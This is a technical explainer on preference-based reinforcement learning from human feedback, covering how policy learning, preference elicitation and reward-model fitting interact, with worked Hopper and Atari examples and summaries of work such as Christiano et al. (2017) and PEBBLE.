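# Running policy learning, preference elicitation and reward-model fitting together in preference-based reinforcement learning

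## The three processes and what passes between them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that its later actions bring in more reward. Normally an engineer writes the formula for the reward. Here, people watch pairs of short recordings of the system's behaviour and say which is better, and a separate network fitted to their answers supplies the reward. Much of the literature uses the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the same idea or a somewhat wider one. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) count comparisons as one of several kinds of feedback, which also include corrections and numerical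 scores.

The method exists because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of sensor readings, and an approximate function often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but few could do so for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

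The best-known case from Christiano and colleagues is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The goal was for it to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, and it is unclear how an engineer would write a reward for that. They trained this behavior using 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour to make.

### The parts and the circuit

The policy is the system in training, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. For Hopper, roughly speaking, joint positions and speeds go in and motor torques come out. A run of the policy leaves a record of observations and actions, the trajectory, and a short stretch of that record is a segment:

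$$\sigma = \big((o_0,a_0),(o_1,a_1),\ldots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big)$$

A preference query is a pair of segments put to a person, and the recorded answer is a label. The reward model $\hat r$ is a network that takes an observation and an action and returns a score. It stands in for the true reward, meaning whatever the person actually values or, in many experiments, a hidden score that a program uses to answer in the person's place. The policy never receives the true reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the expected sum of predicted rewards,

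$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat r(o_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$ (0.995 in the robot experiments) makes early reward count slightly more than late reward.

Three processes keep all this going in the 2017 design:

1. Policy learning. The policy acts in the simulator, produces trajectories, and changes so as to earn more predicted reward.
2. Preference elicitation. A selection routine picks pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows them to a person.
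3. Reward-model fitting. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with the labels collected so far.

Policy learning sends trajectories to elicitation, elicitation sends labels to fitting, and fitting sends the reward model's updated parameters back to policy learning. The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training while a person is still looking at a clip.

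Suppose that early in training Hopper pushes off, tips backwards and lands on its side. The simulator records the fall as part of a longer trajectory. The selection routine samples about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as the person will see, and keeps those for which the predictions of several versions of the reward model differ most. One of these pairs shows the fall and Hopper standing still, in clips of 1.5 seconds each. The person presses the left or right arrow key for the better clip, the up key for a tie, or the down key for "can't tell". The person chooses the fall, because tipping backwards is at least the beginning of a flip.

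The software stores the answer as a triple $(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)$, in which $\mu$ puts all its weight on the preferred clip, the fall. A tie would have split the weight evenly, and "can't tell" would have kept the pair out of the database. On its next pass over the data, the fitting process adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the fall's total score relative to the other clip's, using a formula that converts score differences into probabilities of being chosen. The new parameters go to policy learning. Backward rotations that resemble the clip then tend to receive higher predicted rewards, including many that no person will ever watch, and the policy produces them more often. Fuller rotations begin to appear in the trajectories from which the next queries are drawn.

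Information about what the person wants reaches the policy only through the reward model. The person labels clips without seeing the reward model's scores, and the policy is trained on those scores rather than directly on the labels.

### Why a reward model is needed

A person could give the reward directly, as in some earlier methods, where the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. Deep reinforcement learning needs too much experience for this, commonly hundreds or thousands of hours to train a policy. Even the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences*. The 900 queries, each with two 1.5-second clips, came to 45 minutes of footage, and the reward model scored the remaining 69 hours or so.

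Kaufmann and colleagues describe this division of work as a form of semi-supervised learning in which the labelled episodes train the reward model and the unlabelled ones still help refine the policy. This division also means the person doesn't have to be present continuously.

People judged only a small share of the policy's behaviour, and the reported share differs between versions of the paper. Christiano and colleagues report feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment in one abstract, and on about 0.1% in the abstract for the conference proceedings. The settings for their video-game experiments imply about 0.55%, since 5,500 queries with two clips of 25 time steps each make 275,000 steps out of 50 million.

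With so few labels, people's time no longer cost much more than computing. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimate that a day of training on one video game costs about $25 in rented computing, and that 5,000 labels, or roughly five hours of work, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They inferred that reducing the number of labels further would already bring diminishing returns. The estimate counts only the hours spent labelling, and it would not apply to judgements that need an expert or more than a few seconds of attention.

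### What came before, and what the 2017 experiments showed

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011. The work that followed had most of the elements of the later design, at a much smaller scale. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) already used pairs of short clips. Its method treated preferences between the clips as evidence about an unknown target policy and inferred that policy directly, without a reward model. The method needed hand-built features of the situation and a simulator that could start both clips from the same state. It was tested on four small standard problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the preferences came from a program with access to the target policy.

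*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had an expert compare whole runs. The learner demonstrated a policy, and the expert ranked the new run against the best one so far. The learner then updated its estimate of the expert's preferences and searched for a better policy to demonstrate. On two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, the learner needed about 15 rankings to catch up with a method that started from an expert's demonstration. A simulated expert did the ranking here too. The algorithm formed its features by clustering the learner's sensor and motor readings, which Akrour and colleagues stress takes no knowledge of the task. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in this line of work as hand-coded, which is not quite accurate for *APRIL*. The method was still limited by its assumption that preferences are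 a weighted sum of such features.

Two years later, in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. Their method again needed few interactions: two on average for a cart and pole, 15 for keeping a bicycle upright and 30 for a 25-cell grid. They also trained a real humanoid robot, Nao, to reach simple target poses.

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 contribution was mostly scale. They moved to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari video games, replaced the weighted features with neural networks, and got many of their answers from people who knew nothing about the algorithm. Using short clips let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, with less than ten times as much human time.

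Most of their experiments used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the policy and used only to measure the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, though training on learned rewards was less stable. Contractors answered most of the queries, following brief instructions and taking three to five seconds per query on average. For Hopper's standard task of moving forward, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as a program's error-free labels to equally useful, except on Ant, a walking robot. There they were more useful, apparently because the instructions put standing upright first, which was a helpful hint. With 1,400 of the program's labels, results were slightly better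 than with the true reward.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels per game, were mixed. With synthetic labels, the policy matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, did so more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never did on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On the racing game Enduro, they worked better than training on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. On Qbert, the policy trained with human labels never got past the first level. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* says the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout, though the paper records some improvement on Breakout. Each human-labelled curve, for both robots and games, comes from a single run, so small differences between human and synthetic labels mean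 little.

These are results from the early days of the field. The part that has lasted is the circuit.

### Three ways of running the processes

The simplest arrangement is to run the processes once, in sequence: collect the labels, fit the reward model, freeze it, and train the policy against it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the labels also record why a person preferred a trajectory, and the reward model stays fixed throughout policy training. The usual recipe for language models is similar, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reward-model training and then reinforcement learning, as outlined in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026). Developers can check the reward model before they train the policy against it, but the labels can only cover behaviour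 that existed before policy training began.

Alternating rounds bring in newer behaviour. In Kaufmann and colleagues' generic algorithm, each round draws queries from stored trajectories, adds the answers to the data, refits the reward model, and then collects new trajectories and updates the policy. The 2012 and 2014 loops worked this way, with one ranking per round. Larger rounds suit a group of labellers better, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects trajectory pairs in batches partly so that many people can answer at once. Within a round the policy trains on a fixed reward, which makes its progress easier to interpret. If the rounds alternate strictly, though, labelling and policy training each have to wait for the other to finish.

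Running all three processes at the same time, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, removes the waiting. Labels enter the database as people give them, fitting never stops, and the policy trains on the newest version of the reward model. This approach is not sharply distinct from alternating rounds, since very short rounds come close to continuous operation, and even the 2017 runs began with a batch of comparisons from an untrained policy.

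In the 2017 paper, "asynchronous" describes how the three processes relate to one another. In work on language models, including the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), asynchronous training usually means that some machines generate responses while others update the policy. The reward model can stay frozen throughout, so a system can be asynchronous in this second sense and still run the three processes strictly in sequence.

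### Each process learns from data that another is changing

When the three processes run simultaneously, each depends on inputs that the others keep changing. Alternating rounds have the same problem to a lesser degree. The policy's reward function changes whenever new reward parameters arrive, so the policy trains in a non-stationary environment, one whose rules change during learning. Kaufmann and colleagues list this among the difficulties specific to the field. The reward model's data also change, because they come from clips that earlier versions of the policy produced, and each policy update alters the visitation distribution, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and action. The selection routine chooses among recent clips using a reward model fitted to older ones, and the policy has changed again by the time the answer comes back.

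Hopper's early labels, collected when it could only topple, rank toppling above standing still. They contain almost no information about whether a fast spin that ends on the robot's head is better than a slow one that ends on its foot. Once the policy can do both, it needs that distinction, and the reward model will still give each spin a score that looks reliable. This is reward-model lag, in which the policy has moved to behaviour that the labels do not cover. Christiano and colleagues saw the consequence when they gathered all their queries at the start of training, and Pong policies sometimes learned to keep a rally going indefinitely rather than score points.

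Problems can also start with the queries. Akrour and colleagues found in 2014 that poor early demonstrations led to a poor model of the user's preferences, which then produced uninformative queries. Their simulated user made more mistakes as a result, because runs that are all bad and nearly equal are hard to rank. The timing of human labels can also affect learning. The one human-labelled run on Hopper's standard task made irregular progress, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to a contractor departing from the usual labelling schedule.

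## Fitting the reward model while labels keep arriving

A label records which of two clips a person preferred, but training the policy requires a reward at every time step. To infer these rewards from labels, Christiano and colleagues treated a clip's value as the sum of the rewards at its steps and assumed that people usually, but not always, choose the clip with the higher sum. Fitting the reward model then means finding step rewards that make the recorded choices likely.

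### From answers to scores

The formula goes back to Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. For two segments it reads

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first segment, $o^1_t$ and $a^1_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of that segment, and $\hat P$ is the predicted probability. The formula depends only on $d$, the first sum minus the second, and reduces to $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

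If the reward model's scores over the two Hopper clips add up to 3 for the fall and 2 for standing still, the predicted probability that the person prefers the fall is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 0.731.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\mathcal D}\big(m\log p+(1-m)\log(1-p)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the database of labels, $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment of a pair, and $m$ is the share of the label's weight on that segment: 1 if the person chose it, 0 if they chose the other, and 0.5 for a tie. The label adds $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ to the loss if the person chooses the fall, and 1.313 if they choose standing still. In the second case, training will push the two sums towards the opposite order.

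If the reward model's sums for two clips are 3 and 2, a tie label gives a loss of 0.813. The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the sums are equal, so fitting to a tie draws the two scores together. A "can't tell" answer has no effect on the fit. Someone who presses "tie" for clips they can't make out is therefore training the reward model to score them equally.

Ties are useful as long as they aren't too common, according to Christiano and colleagues. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested this with simulated teachers that were imperfect in different ways. On the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk, a teacher that marked near-equal clips as ties led to better policies than one that always picked a winner. So did a teacher that skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour. Wrong answers were more harmful, and policies often did poorly when the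 teacher reversed 10% of its choices.

A single label doesn't show which step of a clip made the difference. The reward model can learn this only from many labels, as some kinds of step keep turning up in the preferred clips. When Christiano and colleagues tried comparing single steps instead of clips on the robot tasks, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. They also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward, calculated by a program, instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were difficult to predict. On Atari, where they clipped the rewards and effectively predicted only their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

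### Allowing for mistaken answers

In the basic formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. People don't behave like this. They press the wrong key at some roughly constant rate, however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, with each clip equally likely to be chosen:

$$\hat P'=0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

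The Hopper prediction falls slightly, from 0.731 to 0.708. The effect is much larger when an answer contradicts a confident prediction. The table shows the loss from one such answer and how strongly the answer pushes the two summed scores towards each other, measured by the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between them.

| Gap between the summed rewards | Cost, basic formula | Cost, 10% random | Push, basic formula | Push, 10% random |
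|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

At a gap of 8, the loss drops from about 8.0 to about 3.0. It can never go above 3.0, because every answer has a predicted probability of at least 0.05. The gradient almost disappears at that gap, so one accidental wrong answer can't dominate the fit.

This protection can also delay corrections in a running loop. If the reward model is confidently wrong about some new behaviour, the first correct labels on it look just like labelling mistakes and have just as little effect. Several labels with smaller score gaps, on clips that share features with the new behaviour, may have to lower its score first.

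Lee and colleagues tested a related method, label smoothing, and found only marginal gains on a simulated walker with a teacher that was wrong 10% of the time. They replaced each label $y$ with $0.9y+0.05$. This discourages the reward model from predicting gaps much above 2.9, but it doesn't cap the loss from a mistaken label. At a gap of 8, a label that contradicts the prediction still produces a loss of about 7.6. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against the 2017 assumption, which changes the prediction instead of the label.

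### The missing zero point

Suppose that every step's reward goes up by a constant $c$. In segments of $k$ steps, both sums rise by $kc$, and the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{kc}\,e^{S_1}}{e^{kc}\,e^{S_1}+e^{kc}\,e^{S_2}}=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the original sums. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes no prediction, so no number of labels can determine the reward's zero point. This holds only for segments of equal length. If one segment had 50 steps and the other 40, adding 0.1 per step would shift the difference by 1 point in favour of the longer segment. Lee and colleagues never compare segments of different lengths.

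The labels constrain the scale of the scores only weakly. Doubling every score would turn the Hopper prediction of 0.731 into 0.881, and noisy answers would show that this was too confident. But if the answers are consistent, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow, and the scores' final size depends largely on how long training runs and how strongly the designers penalise large weights. Two fits to nearly the same labels could therefore rank every clip identically but give rewards that differ by a factor of ten.

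These differences affect policy training. With the robot tasks' discount of 0.995, adding 0.1 to the predicted reward at every step raises the expected discounted total over a long run by 20 without making any behaviour better. Scale matters because the policy's training objective also includes terms of fixed size, such as the entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied. If the predicted rewards become ten times larger, the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to them, and the policy explores less.

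Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They set the standard deviation to 1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let them keep the training settings already tuned for the real game scores. Lee and colleagues instead passed the output through a tanh function, which keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1 but lets the zero point move within that range. New labels are meant to change which behaviour scores higher, and neither method can remove that change.

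### Several reward models, and a check on overfitting

Many different reward functions can fit a few hundred labels. The 2017 design deals with this partly by training an ensemble, usually of three networks, and averaging their scores. Each network trains on $n$ labels drawn at random with replacement from a database of $n$, so some labels appear two or three times and others not at all. Christiano and colleagues normalise each network's output before averaging, because a network whose scores were ten times larger than the others' would otherwise determine nearly every comparison.

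They also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, as a validation set for each network. This fraction probably comes from the resampling. When $n$ labels are drawn with replacement from a set of $n$, the chance of missing a particular label is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows. With 700 labels, each resample would leave out about 257, which could be used to test that network without removing any more labels from its training data.

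Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of $\ell_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising individual answers and needs a stronger penalty. A ratio below this range suggests that the penalty is stopping the network from learning what the labels contain. Adjusting the penalty is useful when the amount of data keeps changing. A robot run with 700 labels began with about 175 labels on an untrained policy's behaviour, and a penalty strong enough for 175 labels may be too strong for 700.

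This check doesn't test the reward model on behaviour that the policy has only just discovered, because the held-out labels concern the same past behaviour as the training labels. A good ratio shows only that the reward model fits what people have already seen.

It is hard to tell from the 2017 tests how much the ensemble itself contributes. Christiano and colleagues normally chose queries by how much the networks disagreed, so when they tried a single network, they also had to switch to random queries. Later designs have kept the ensemble but often dropped the resampling. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes training each network independently on the same labels and averaging their outputs. Every network then learns from all the labels, which is valuable when there are few, but designers who want validation data have to set it aside separately.

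### Which labels to keep

In a running loop, unlike with a fixed dataset, there may be reason to discard the oldest labels, because they describe behaviour that the policy no longer produces. In the Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels and looped over them continuously, so that new labels would carry enough weight once the total became large. They describe no such limit for the robot tasks, which used far fewer labels.

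Keeping only the last 3,000 labels in the buffer modestly increased the share of new ones. By the end of an Atari run with 5,500 labels, the newest 100 made up 3.3% of the buffer, compared with 1.8% of everything collected. Because queries were most frequent early on, the buffer would reach back to around step 7 or 8 million of 50 million by the published schedule. It mainly removed clips from the untrained policy and the first stage of learning.

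New labels also have some advantage without any buffer, because answers that the reward model gets wrong affect its training more than answers it already predicts well. At a gap of 3 under the basic formula, a contradicted prediction produces a gradient about 20 times as large as a confirmed one. Old labels can still outweigh new ones if there are hundreds of times as many, or if a small or heavily regularised network can't fit both groups at once. The reward model then still makes the distinctions that mattered early in training, such as toppling against standing still, but is poor at distinguishing between two kinds of backflip.

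The reward model can also forget what it learned earlier. Once Hopper flips reliably, recent clips contain few falls. If the buffer holds only those clips, the score for lying on the ground can rise as the network adjusts to finer distinctions, because nothing in the training data keeps it low. The policy may then drift back towards falling, and people would have to give the same answers again.

Marta, Holk and colleagues (*FLoRA*, 2025) measured a severe form of this, which they call catastrophic reward forgetting. They started with reward models that already worked for a task, then collected a small set of labels expressing a new style preference. In one simulated task, a robot arm had learned to close a drawer, and 200 new labels favoured closing it from the right. After training on the new labels alone, the reward model gave high scores only to a narrow range of situations. A policy trained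 on it avoided the left side but might push against the table instead of the drawer.

Co-training fits the reward model to the old and new labels together. In a button-pressing task with 200 new labels, the average return on the original task was 1,035 after co-training and 210 after training on new labels only. Co-training preserved more of the original performance in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and label count, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A real four-legged robot that had to follow a person succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials after training on new labels alone.

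Their own method keeps the old labels' influence without needing the labels. It freezes the original weights $\psi_0$ and learns a small correction, so that a layer's weights become $\psi_0+\psi_B\psi_A$. Together, $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ have far fewer parameters than $\psi_0$, and $\psi_B$ starts at zero, so the reward model initially behaves as before. The method preserved more of the original performance than co-training, again in 11 of 12 cases, and the real robot succeeded in 65% of trials. On the new style, co-training did better in seven of the 12 cases.

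These experiments were harsher than a normal running loop because the person's wishes changed as well as the behaviour, and the simplest method dropped every old label at once, while a rolling buffer always keeps some. They still suggest that age alone is a poor reason to delete a label. An old answer about falling, for example, is usually still true. If there is enough storage and computing power, keeping all the labels and sampling the recent ones more often gives new behaviour extra weight with less risk of forgetting.

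### Updating in place or starting again

When new labels arrive, the designers can continue training the existing network, or they can start with fresh weights and fit all the chosen labels again. The choice affects the result because neural network training stops well short of a true minimum of the loss, so the fitted model depends partly on its starting weights. The starting point would not matter if training reached a true minimum, as it does in the online procedure that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Each round of that procedure adds one comparison from the current policy and then finds the reward function that minimises a loss over all the comparisons so far.

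Christiano and colleagues kept training the same reward networks as new labels arrived, and so did Lee and colleagues, whose algorithm adds each batch of answers to one growing dataset. This takes little compute, and the reward usually changes by small steps, which makes policy learning easier. Some work on language models restarts reward-model training instead. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the reward model starts from the same base model in every round. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of Meta's social chat models, with new reward-model training in each development cycle. They started their preference models from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, and trained them on the consolidated preference data.

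The main argument for training the reward model from scratch is that a trained network can be a bad starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two related problems. In plasticity loss, a network gradually becomes less able to learn anything new, for example because some of its units stop responding to any input. In primacy bias, a network overfits to early experience, which it has sampled more often because that experience has been stored for longer. Early labels in a growing set are also sampled more often, because the clips from the untrained policy are there for every pass.

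The usual remedy is to reset the last layers of the network periodically and retrain them on the stored data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds gentler options, including $\ell_2$ regularisation and shrink-and-perturb, which scales the weights down and adds noise. The 2017 reward models already used $\ell_2$ regularisation, but for a different reason. Some of this research concerns continual learning in general, and some concerns networks that choose actions or estimate future reward, so it doesn't establish that the problem is as severe in reward models. Reward models are often small, and they learn from fixed answers, whereas networks that estimate future reward learn from their own changing estimates.

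Retraining the reward model from scratch can produce a network that agrees with the old one on every label but differs widely on behaviour that no label covers. The policy's reward may then change suddenly without any basis in human preferences. Averaging an ensemble or starting every fit from the same pretrained model reduces this change.

The most detailed recent evidence for updating in place comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their policy was a language model that critiques two responses and then picks the better one. A second network scored the critiques, and its scores formed part of the policy's reward. People had already written critiques for half of the training examples, so a program could compare the policy's latest critiques with these and produce new training targets at every step. The scoring network trained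 on these targets and then scored the policy's critiques for the other half.

They compared this with a scoring network that was frozen after its initial training. Both networks began with similar accuracy, but the frozen one gradually got worse as the policy's critiques changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. The effect on the final policies was smaller. With one base model, the policy's average score over seven benchmarks was 0.5552 with updating and 0.5493 without it. With another, the averages were 0.6356 and 0.6273. These scores have no error bars.

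When Wang and colleagues doubled the scoring network's learning rate and made two passes over each batch, the first base model's score fell to 0.5407, lower than when the scoring network wasn't updated at all. They attributed this to instability, but forgetting could also explain it, since each update used only the newest critiques.

In a larger example, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) updated a reward model and a language model incrementally as people's choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a conventional offline method that used 200,000. They credit the gain to several features, including a network that represents its own uncertainty and an exploration method that uses it, so the result can't show how much came from updating the models incrementally.

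Wang and colleagues did not test refitting the scoring network from scratch, so their results support updating the network over freezing it but don't show which way of updating is better. For now, designers can reasonably choose by how much computing each method needs. The 2017 robot reward models had two layers of 64 units and a few hundred labels, and refitting models this small takes so little computing that designers can run both methods and compare them on held-out labels. With a reward model of 70 billion parameters, a full refit makes sense between rounds, but more frequent updates will probably have to be made in place, with a low learning rate and some older labels in every batch.

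## Training the policy on a reward that keeps changing

Each refit of the reward model changes the reward the policy receives for the same behaviour. Suppose Hopper's early reward model gives 0.8 per step for tipping backwards. Full rotations then appear in the clips, people prefer them to topples, and after the next refit the same tipping movement receives 0.2, even though the robot and simulator are unchanged. By then the policy has spent thousands of steps making topples more likely, and it will keep toppling until further training undoes this.

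Refitting the reward model leaves other parts of the system out of date too. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the policy learns from these estimates. After the refit, the estimates are still based on the old rewards. Some algorithms also store past experience to learn from again, and the stored rewards come from earlier reward models.

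A critic's estimates can become wrong even when the preference order stays the same. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) provides an example from a different problem, choosing causal experiments, where the reward is the quality of the chosen experiment multiplied by a factor that shrinks during training. At any point in training, the better of two experiments earns more. But late in training the factor is about 1/500 of its early size, so a critic fitted only to the early rewards would overestimate the late ones by a factor of about 500. A critic that keeps learning has a smaller error to correct at any one time.

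Normalising the reward model's output removes most changes of this kind, but not changes in how the model ranks behaviours. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) renormalised the output every 100,000 steps in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

### Learning only from fresh behaviour

One protection against outdated rewards is to use an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the policy's current behavior. The policy-gradient methods in the 2017 experiments work this way. The policy acts for a while, the reward model scores each step, and the algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated and less likely if it led to less. The algorithm then discards the data and collects a new batch. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues used A2C (advantage actor-critic) with 16 copies of the game running in parallel and an update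 after every five steps, so each batch held 80 steps. Because each batch was used for only one update, a reward from an old reward model could directly affect only that update.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses policy-gradient methods because they were expected to cope better with a changing reward. The paper doesn't test this against other algorithms. Its evidence is the methods' earlier success in imitation learning, where the reward also changes during training.

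The robot experiments used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far one update can shift the policy's action probabilities. Under a fixed reward, this usually keeps enough variety in the policy's actions, because the policy can't shift to a single action in one update. The limit helps less when the reward changes, because a long series of small updates can still make the policy almost certain to topple. By the time the reward model is refit, the policy hardly ever does anything else, and an on-policy algorithm learns nothing about actions the policy doesn't take, however highly the new reward model would score them. If the policy attempts a rotation on one step in 20, a batch of 80 steps has a 98% chance of containing one, but at one step in 1,000 the chance falls to about 8%.

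Christiano and colleagues therefore used an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. They set it to 0.001 for the Swimmer robot and 0.01 for every other robot, and changed no other settings from values that work well with ordinary rewards. A2C's standard settings already included a bonus of 0.01, which they kept. They report no run without the bonus, so it is unclear how much it helped.

Policy-gradient methods are still not immune, because their critics carry estimates over from one refit to the next. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) derives an upper limit on the critic's error that includes the total change in reward,

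$$\Delta_R=\sum_t \lVert r_{t+1}-r_t\rVert_\infty$$

This measure takes the largest change in reward across all situations and actions at each step, and adds these changes up. Ten refits that each lower one behaviour's reward by 0.1 count as much as a single drop of 1. Refits that lower a reward and then raise it again also count, even though the reward ends where it began. The actual error may be far below the limit, but the way these changes add up is one more reason to avoid refits that change rewards without support from new labels.

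### Reusing old behaviour

Discarding every batch means that the policy needs a lot of interaction with the environment. Off-policy algorithms need much less because they store each step in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it many times. Each entry records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the reward model changes, the stored reward becomes outdated, but the rest of the entry, such as Hopper pushing off and falling, remains accurate. One sample from the buffer can therefore contain two nearly identical falls, one with a reward of 0.8 from the first reward model and the other with 0.2 from the tenth, and the critic has to learn from both.

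Ibarz and colleagues dealt with the changing reward in 2018, using deep Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, on Atari. Their buffer stored experience without rewards, and the current reward model calculated the rewards whenever the algorithm drew a sample.

Older reward models still influenced which entries the algorithm sampled. Each entry's sampling priority depended on how far the critic's estimate had been from its training target when the entry was stored or last used. After a refit, an entry would keep its old priority until the algorithm sampled it again, even if its reward had changed a lot.

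### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) combined a replay buffer with a period of exploration before the first label. Much of the later work on simulated robots builds on this algorithm. PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm whose objective already rewards varied actions.

The policy first explores for 10,000 steps. An untrained policy mostly twitches, and people can't say much about two clips of twitching. During this phase the algorithm therefore supplies a reward of its own,

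$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^k\rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state $s_t$ among the states in the buffer. A posture unlike anything so far earns a lot. If its distance to that neighbour is 2, the reward is 0.69, and once similar postures have brought the distance down to 0.5, it is −0.69. The policy has to keep finding new postures to earn more, and the buffer fills with varied behaviour. At the end of this phase the algorithm keeps the policy and the buffer but starts a new critic.

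Then the labelling sessions begin. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, with a budget of 1,400 labels, a session of 140 queries took place every 20,000 steps, so ten sessions used up the budget. After each session, the algorithm trains its three reward models on all the labels collected so far.

The new reward model then rescores every step in the buffer, overwriting the stored rewards. The first relabelling replaces the exploration rewards, so the steps the policy collected without any goal become training data for the task. SAC trains on the relabelled buffer until the next session, and new steps enter the buffer with the current reward model's scores.

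If the reward model changes only between sessions, relabelling the buffer gives the same rewards as calculating them at each draw, and it usually takes less computation. SAC's batches here held 1,024 steps, so with one update per step the 2018 method would need about 20 million reward calculations between sessions, compared with one million to relabel a buffer of a million steps. But if the reward model changes continuously, as in the 2017 design, a relabelled buffer is out of date almost at once, so calculating rewards at each draw makes more sense.

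In the main experiments, a program answered the queries. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own version of the 2017 method, which used a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). Even with 2,100 labels, this version didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, though with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 labels. On Quadruped-walk, a task with a four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved the results considerably, and exploration improved them further. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects only on this task.

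They also taught Hopper a backflip with 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017. In both cases the researchers answered the queries themselves and judged the result by eye, so the numbers are only a rough measure of the improvement.

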